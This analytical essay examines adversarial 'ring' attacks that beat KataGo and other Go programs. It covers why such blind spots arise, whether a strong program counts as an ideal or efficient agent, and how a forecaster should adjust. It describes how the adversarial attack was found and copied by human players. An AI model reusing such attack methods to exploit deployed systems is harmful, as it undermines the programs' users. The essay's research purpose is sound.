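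A classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features is right about 99.9% of the time, because the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction moves the expected average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. Each shift is small compared with the noise in a single feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

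In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an error rate of at most δ on ordinary inputs can be right under this attack at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

of the time. With δ = 1% and p = 95%, the limit is 19%.

This trade-off doesn't carry over directly to Go because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, perfect play is both strong and robust. A 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues is a closer parallel. They analysed a problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, and a single classifier can be both accurate and robust. Learning the robust classifier still takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. A learner can therefore have plenty of data for good average results but far too little for good worst-case results.

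### Must a limited Go program make mistakes?

A Go program whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of the board's width will misjudge some positions once the board is large enough. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that deciding who wins from a given Go position, on a board of any size and under the basic ko rule, is EXPTIME-complete, so any method that is always right needs time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

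The proof doesn't explain KataGo's trouble with rings, because it covers boards of unlimited size rather than the 19-by-19 board in particular, and it relies on positions far more complicated than the rings that beat KataGo. Limited computation makes some errors unavoidable, but those errors need not be easy to find or easy for a beginner to correct.

Not every bounded learner has a serious blind spot, either. Cepheus learned limit hold'em through a form of self-play, and its exploitability is almost zero. This was possible because the game was small enough for Cepheus to work through every situation, so it didn't need to generalise. This is strong evidence that self-play doesn't create blind spots when it covers the whole game.

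### Do people have blind spots too?

People learn from far fewer games than KataGo does, but amateurs can defend against all the known ring attacks without a new lesson for each shape. Limited experience alone therefore doesn't explain KataGo's error. People seem to learn a more general idea of what it means to surround a group, although none of these experiments shows how.

The comparison is also one-sided, because researchers looked for KataGo's mistakes and then asked whether people would make them. The human-robustness test that Tseng and colleagues use has the same limitation, since it can't reveal a weakness that people share.

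Nobody appears to have searched for human blind spots in Go as hard as researchers have searched for KataGo's. The original cyclic adversary played about a million games against KataGo networks that did not learn from their losses. A person playing ten games a day would need about 270 years to play that many, and would start to adapt after the first few defeats. Adapting is a real defense, but it also means that the lack of a known trick against people is weak evidence that their judgement has no such gaps.

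There are hints that humans have blind spots too. Tigran Petrosian, a former world chess champion, fell for Hazai's fortress trap. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) found that image changes designed to fool neural networks also bias people's choices, but the effect is much weaker than in classifiers, which change their label completely.

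Attacking a network that imitates people would not settle the question either, because the attacker could find mistakes that the network makes but those people do not. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on strong players' games misjudged rings that those players could presumably read.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing studies changed the network or the training data, but none changed both and then trained new adversaries against every version. Researchers could start with the convolutional and mixed networks that learned from human games, then train the same two architectures by ordinary self-play and by self-play from varied positions, for a total of six networks. They would need to match the networks in playing strength and count how often large rings appear in each set of games. They could then train a new adversary against each network,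 using the same amount of computation each time.

If design matters most, both adversaries and humans should find the mixed networks harder to beat, whatever games those networks learned from. If self-play itself is harmful, the networks trained by ordinary self-play should be easier to beat than the others, even after researchers add or remove games to make rings equally common in all the training data. If rarity matters most, adding rings should help every network by a similar amount, and removing them should undo the benefit. If any learner that has to generalise this far has blind spots, the adversaries should eventually beat all six networks, perhaps with attacks that don't involve rings.

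## When does treating a strong program as an ideal player give wrong forecasts?

A forecaster needs to know when KataGo's misjudgment of rings will decide a game, but not why KataGo misjudges them. A forecaster who assumes that KataGo plays ideally will predict the right winner in almost every game against an amateur, but the wrong one in most games against a strong amateur who has learned the ring attack. Other forecasts depend on what "ideally" means. Writers on rational agents use at least three standards, and a blind spot doesn't violate all of them.

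### Perfect players and efficient players

KataGo errs even in simple endgames, so it is not a perfect player. Cepheus comes close to perfect play only because limit hold'em is such a small game.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that believing one chess player is stronger than another helps him predict who will win, but not the stronger player's next move. He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and would make the same guesses for a lesser grandmaster.

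Efficiency is a weaker standard. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. For the agent's estimates, one way to write this is

E[v̂ − v | I] = 0,

where v is the true value, v̂ is the agent's estimate and I is everything the observer knows. The agent may be wrong, but the observer can't say in which direction. Arbital compares this to share prices, which are often wrong although hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in a large company's price over the next month. For the agent's actions, efficiency means that its strategy works at least as well as the best one the observer can think of.

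KataGo's estimates of its winning chances fail this test for any observer who knows about rings. With 4,096 visits, KataGo won only 2.7% of its games against the cyclic adversary, but for most of the game it typically put its chances above 99%, about 96 percentage points too high. Someone who checked all of KataGo's 99% estimates would probably find them accurate, because rings are rare in ordinary games.

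The same network can therefore be efficient relative to one person and not another. Wu could predict some of KataGo's errors around rings before the attack became public. Most players could predict them only afterwards, although the network had not changed.

Efficiency also implies that anyone who thinks they have found a better move than the program's should conclude that their own move has a flaw, or that the program's move is better than it looks. Arbital does not extend this to the best human players, who may still find improvements on a chess program's moves, but it holds that an ordinary person will never see a chess program make a mistake they can understand as one.

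Trusting a strong program over one's own judgment is usually good advice, but it fails for rings of stones in Go. A beginner who saw how to save KataGo's ring but trusted the program would have rejected a correct idea. Chess fortresses can mislead a trusting observer in the same way.

One comment on the Arbital entry gives a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence predicts its own remaining errors better than people can. If people could predict an error, the AI could predict it too and would already have corrected it. But a program can be good at a task without being good at finding its own errors in it. The second assumption fails for KataGo, which plays Go far better than its adversary but is far worse than the adversary at predicting its own mistakes around rings.

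Another commenter argues that efficiency is a basic requirement, since an AI that isn't efficient in any domain could not even play superhuman chess. KataGo is evidence against this because it beats professionals at Go but makes errors that a club player can predict. A critic in the same discussion argues that efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects people care about but necessary for few of them, which fits the Go evidence better.

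### The best program for a given machine

The third standard allows for limited computing power. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start with a perfectly rational agent, which chooses the best action in every situation. No real program can do this in chess under tournament rules, because a program that searched to the end of the game would lose on time. They therefore ask for the best program instead of the best action. For a machine M and a set of environments E that occur with probabilities p(E), a bounded-optimal program l maximises

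Σ p(E) V(l, M, E),

where V is the program's average result and the maximum covers only programs that M can run. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them scores highest at chess against a given population of grandmasters. Nobody knows which.

A bounded-optimal program can make errors that an outsider can predict. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a program can use procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. If the deadline is six seconds, the best program always uses the procedure of quality 0.5. An observer with more time could run the 0.7 procedure and predict where the program will go wrong.

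Bounded optimality permits some blind spots too. Let w be the share of games in which an opponent attacks a ring. Suppose that judging rings correctly would raise the program's win rate by g in those games, but use up capacity and lower it by d in all others. The repair improves the average only if

w × g > (1 − w) × d.

If g is 0.97 and d is 0.001, the repair is worthwhile once about one game in a thousand involves a ring attack. Before 2022 practically none did, so the best possible program against KataGo's usual opponents could have had this blind spot. The loss in ordinary play, d, can be substantial, since nine rounds of training against ring attacks noticeably weakened KataGo there.

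A bounded-optimal program is the best one that exists within given limits on computing resources, and training may not find it. KataGo's 2022 network was not bounded-optimal. Its developers describe the newer transformer networks as stronger for the same computation, and a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that counting the liberties of a ring of stones correctly would have taken only a little more memory.

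In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) argue that an agent should keep computing only while the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the delay. This sensible rule could make KataGo's problem worse. When every move appears to win with 99% probability, more search seems to have almost no value, so a program that followed the rule would stop early in the positions where it most needs to continue.

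Gershman and colleagues also explain some human errors as by-products of limited computation. A reader who considers only a few interpretations of a sentence may stick with an early one after later words have ruled it out. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) develops this into a general method for studying the mind that combines rational principles with realistic limits on thinking. The approach can predict particular errors, but only after a researcher has identified the relevant limit. It also assumes that a system uses its resources well, which capable systems may not do. In *R³-Bench* (2026), five of six language models could solve more than half the problems, but only one reached 50% for adjusting its strategy sensibly to a shared budget.

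### How much does one blind spot cost a forecaster?

Suppose a forecaster gives KataGo a 99.9% chance against any opponent of amateur strength. We can score each forecast with the −ln p penalty from earlier, measured in units called nats. The cyclic adversary beats KataGo in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, so the average penalty in those games is

0.973 × (−ln 0.001) + 0.027 × (−ln 0.999) ≈ 6.72 nats.

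If KataGo really does win 99.9% of its other games, the average penalty in those is only

0.999 × (−ln 0.999) + 0.001 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.0079 nats.

If the adversary plays in 1% of all games, those games contribute 0.01 × 6.72 = 0.0672 nats to the overall average penalty, and the other 99% contribute 0.0078. The adversary's games therefore account for about 90% of the forecaster's total penalty. The two kinds of game would contribute equally if the adversary played in about one game in 850.

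A forecaster who assumed KataGo plays perfectly would do even worse. They would give KataGo a 100% chance of winning from any position that is won under perfect play, so a single loss from such a position would make their penalty infinite.

The forecaster can repair the model by adding an exception for opponents who play for a ring. How much this helps depends on what the forecaster knows:

| What the forecaster knows | Chance given to KataGo | Average penalty per game |
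|---|---|---|
| Nothing about rings | 99.9% in every game | 0.0750 |
| 1% of games are ring attacks, but not which ones | 98.9% in every game | 0.0593 |
| Which games are ring attacks, but not how well they work | 50% in those games | 0.0148 |
| Which games are ring attacks and how often they succeed | 3% in those games | 0.0091 |

Knowing how common the attacks are removes only about a fifth of the penalty, while recognising them removes four-fifths, even if the forecaster then has no idea who will win. The forecaster could recognise an attack from the opponent's earlier games or from the board. In the game described earlier, an observer who understood the attack could have changed their forecast many moves before KataGo's own estimate fell.

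The exception also has to specify the program, because the same adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. A forecaster who gave Leela Zero a 3% chance in those games would receive an average penalty of about 3.3 nats, compared with 0.42 for the original 99.9% forecast. The exception can also go out of date, because later KataGo networks resist this adversary but lose to new ones.

How much the blind spot hurts the forecaster also depends on the scoring rule. If the forecaster only had to name the winner, the original model would be right in 98.9% of games and the repaired one in 99.9%. The blind spot greatly worsens the forecaster's log score because the original model was so confident, and the log score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

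### Are these programs superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players can beat it. Its author had been certain that Go programs soundly understood liberties and living groups, which are among the simplest ideas in the game. The post originally said Go had been "unsolved", but the author changed the title after commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody had done for Go.

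Other commenters questioned who had really beaten KataGo, since a computer found the strategy and a person only carried it out. The author compared this to preparing for a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If a player studied Carlsen's games with a computer, found a refutation of a favourite opening and beat him with it, the win would still be the player's. A critic replied that if the player had queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be unclear who deserved the credit. The author answered that nobody can memorise all the variations, so the computer has to supply a general idea, and playing chess consists of applying general ideas.

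The analogy with Carlsen holds for forecasts, because the result depends on what the opponent knows, not on where the opponent learned it. But the analogy has a limit, as its author recognises. Exploiting any weakness in Carlsen's play would probably take another elite grandmaster, while the adversary that beats KataGo loses to novices.

One critic thought only KataGo had the flaw, but withdrew the objection after a member of Wang's team described the results against other programs. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. A person who won that often against the world's top player would be rated about 3,245, which is high enough to be in the top 250.

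Much of this dispute is about what "superhuman" means. Both sides would expect KataGo to beat a professional who plays normally and to lose to Pelrine's ring attack. KataGo is superhuman if the word refers to results against people who play their usual game, but the 2022 network is not if it means that no person can beat the program after preparing for it.

Wang and colleagues claim that making a program more capable does not always make it robust enough. The Go results support this, although deeper search reduced the adversary's win rate.

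### Does it matter that KataGo was frozen?

A second LessWrong discussion, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, presents the attack as evidence that current machine learning lacks something important that people have. According to the post, some bizarre sequence of moves might confuse a professional, but another person probably couldn't learn to produce it.

A commenter replies with a thought experiment in which a program plays a Go professional, then travels back in time to play the same professional again, millions of times. The professional never remembers the earlier games. An expert who studied the results might find a blind spot that the professional never noticed. Unlike any human player, KataGo has faced a search much like this.

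Critics of this reply point out that people already have strong reasons to look for such tricks against one another, yet nobody beats Go professionals by confusing them with senseless moves. Its defenders cite optical illusions, stage magic and fraud, some of which work on the same person repeatedly. These examples show that people can be exploited in general, but they are poor evidence about Go, where no comparable trick against people is known.

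We can forecast how a program will play without knowing whether people have similar blind spots. Wang and colleagues note that developers commonly deploy a trained model with fixed weights, so a program that loses to an attack today will be just as vulnerable tomorrow. Attacking a fixed program is therefore a realistic test of the software people use, although it is an unfair comparison of human and machine learning because the program can't learn from its losses.

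### Does the cost of finding an attack protect the program?

A critic could reasonably say that few opponents have the resources that finding the cyclic attack took, which were more than 2,000 V100-days and free access to KataGo's outputs. To see how far this protects KataGo, let F be the cost of finding an attack, r the cost of using it once and g the gain from each use. Someone who finds the attack and uses it n times comes out ahead if

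n × (g − r) > F.

Anyone who learns the attack from its discoverer avoids F, so using it is worthwhile for them whenever g > r. The difficulty of discovering the attack can delay its first use, but it doesn't discourage the people who copy it.

Pelrine's wins showed that the ring attack took little effort to copy. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, another volunteer-built program. They also report that someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili beat KataGo after giving it nine stones, as Pelrine had.

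People may even be better than the adversary at using the attack against other programs. An experienced player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explains that the adversary relies on memorised sequences to set up a ring. A person who understands why the ring is vulnerable can adjust when another program chooses different moves.

Attacks are not always this easy to reuse. Pelrine found that the gift attack failed against deeper search. A forecaster should therefore ask both whether a program has found an attack and whether people can carry it out.

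The ideal-agent model predicted KataGo's results so well for years because the blind spot was hard to find. A forecaster in 2021 who gave KataGo a 99.9% chance of beating any amateur would have had an excellent record, with no sign in it that amateurs would later use the blind spot to win.

### Could a more general system notice and adapt?

Several commenters in the second discussion point out that a person who lost a large ring once or twice would probably work out what had gone wrong. KataGo can't do this, because its network changes only when its developers retrain it. A system that learned from its own defeats might close a blind spot after a few games.

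Libratus came closer to this, since its nightly repairs limited how long opponents could profit from a gap in its strategy. But the repairs worked only because the unusual bets were easy to identify and the program had a reliable method for calculating replies. A Go program would have to identify the ring as the cause of its trouble, rather than something else in a game of 300 moves.

It would also have to learn a defence general enough to work against new kinds of ring. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* predicted that a network unable to recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them in one corner, then lose to rings in another, and forget the first defence while learning the second. This was only partly right, because Tseng and colleagues' repaired networks kept losing to new kinds of ring but could still beat the old adversaries.

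Commenters disagree about whether larger models will learn from so few examples. One side cites evidence that bigger language models learn more from the same data, while the other doubts that this would let them recover quickly from an attack in Go. None of them cites a test in which a general system learned Go, met an unfamiliar attack and had to recover. Such fast learning is plausible, but KataGo lacks it, and a forecaster should check for it in any other system.

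A system that adapts by learning from its defeats also has to lose at least once first. If it needs three losses to learn, an attacker can win three games. Those losses hardly matter over a thousand casual games, but they could decide a short match.

### When should a forecaster make an exception?

A blind spot changes a forecast when opponents know about it or can find it cheaply, when they gain something by using it, and when the system can't adapt in time. A rough estimate multiplies the probabilities:

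share of games affected = P(opponent knows an attack) × P(opponent uses it, given that they know it) × P(system is still vulnerable).

If one opponent in ten knows a working attack, one in five of those uses it, and the system is still vulnerable half the time, the share of games with a successful attack is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%, as in the log-score example. These numbers are invented, but because the factors are multiplied, the ideal-agent forecast can stay accurate if any one of them is close to zero.

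Before 2022, the limiting factor for KataGo was knowledge of the attack. For its ordinary endgame errors, it is the gain, which is usually a point or less. In chess, a player has reason to aim for a fortress against an engine only if they are content with a draw or expect the engine to refuse one, as Rybka did against Nakamura. The ring attack met all three conditions once it became public, because it was easy to copy, won whole games and worked on programs that could not learn from losing.

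A forecaster who knows of no attack can still allow for one by being less confident. If the forecaster lowers KataGo's chance from 99.9% to 98.9% in every game against amateurs, the average penalty rises by about 0.008 nats in ordinary games and falls by about 2.3 in games against the cyclic adversary. The change lowers the overall penalty if more than about one game in 300 is such an attack. Before 2022, the forecaster would have had no record for estimating that rate and would have had to judge how hard anyone had looked for an attack.
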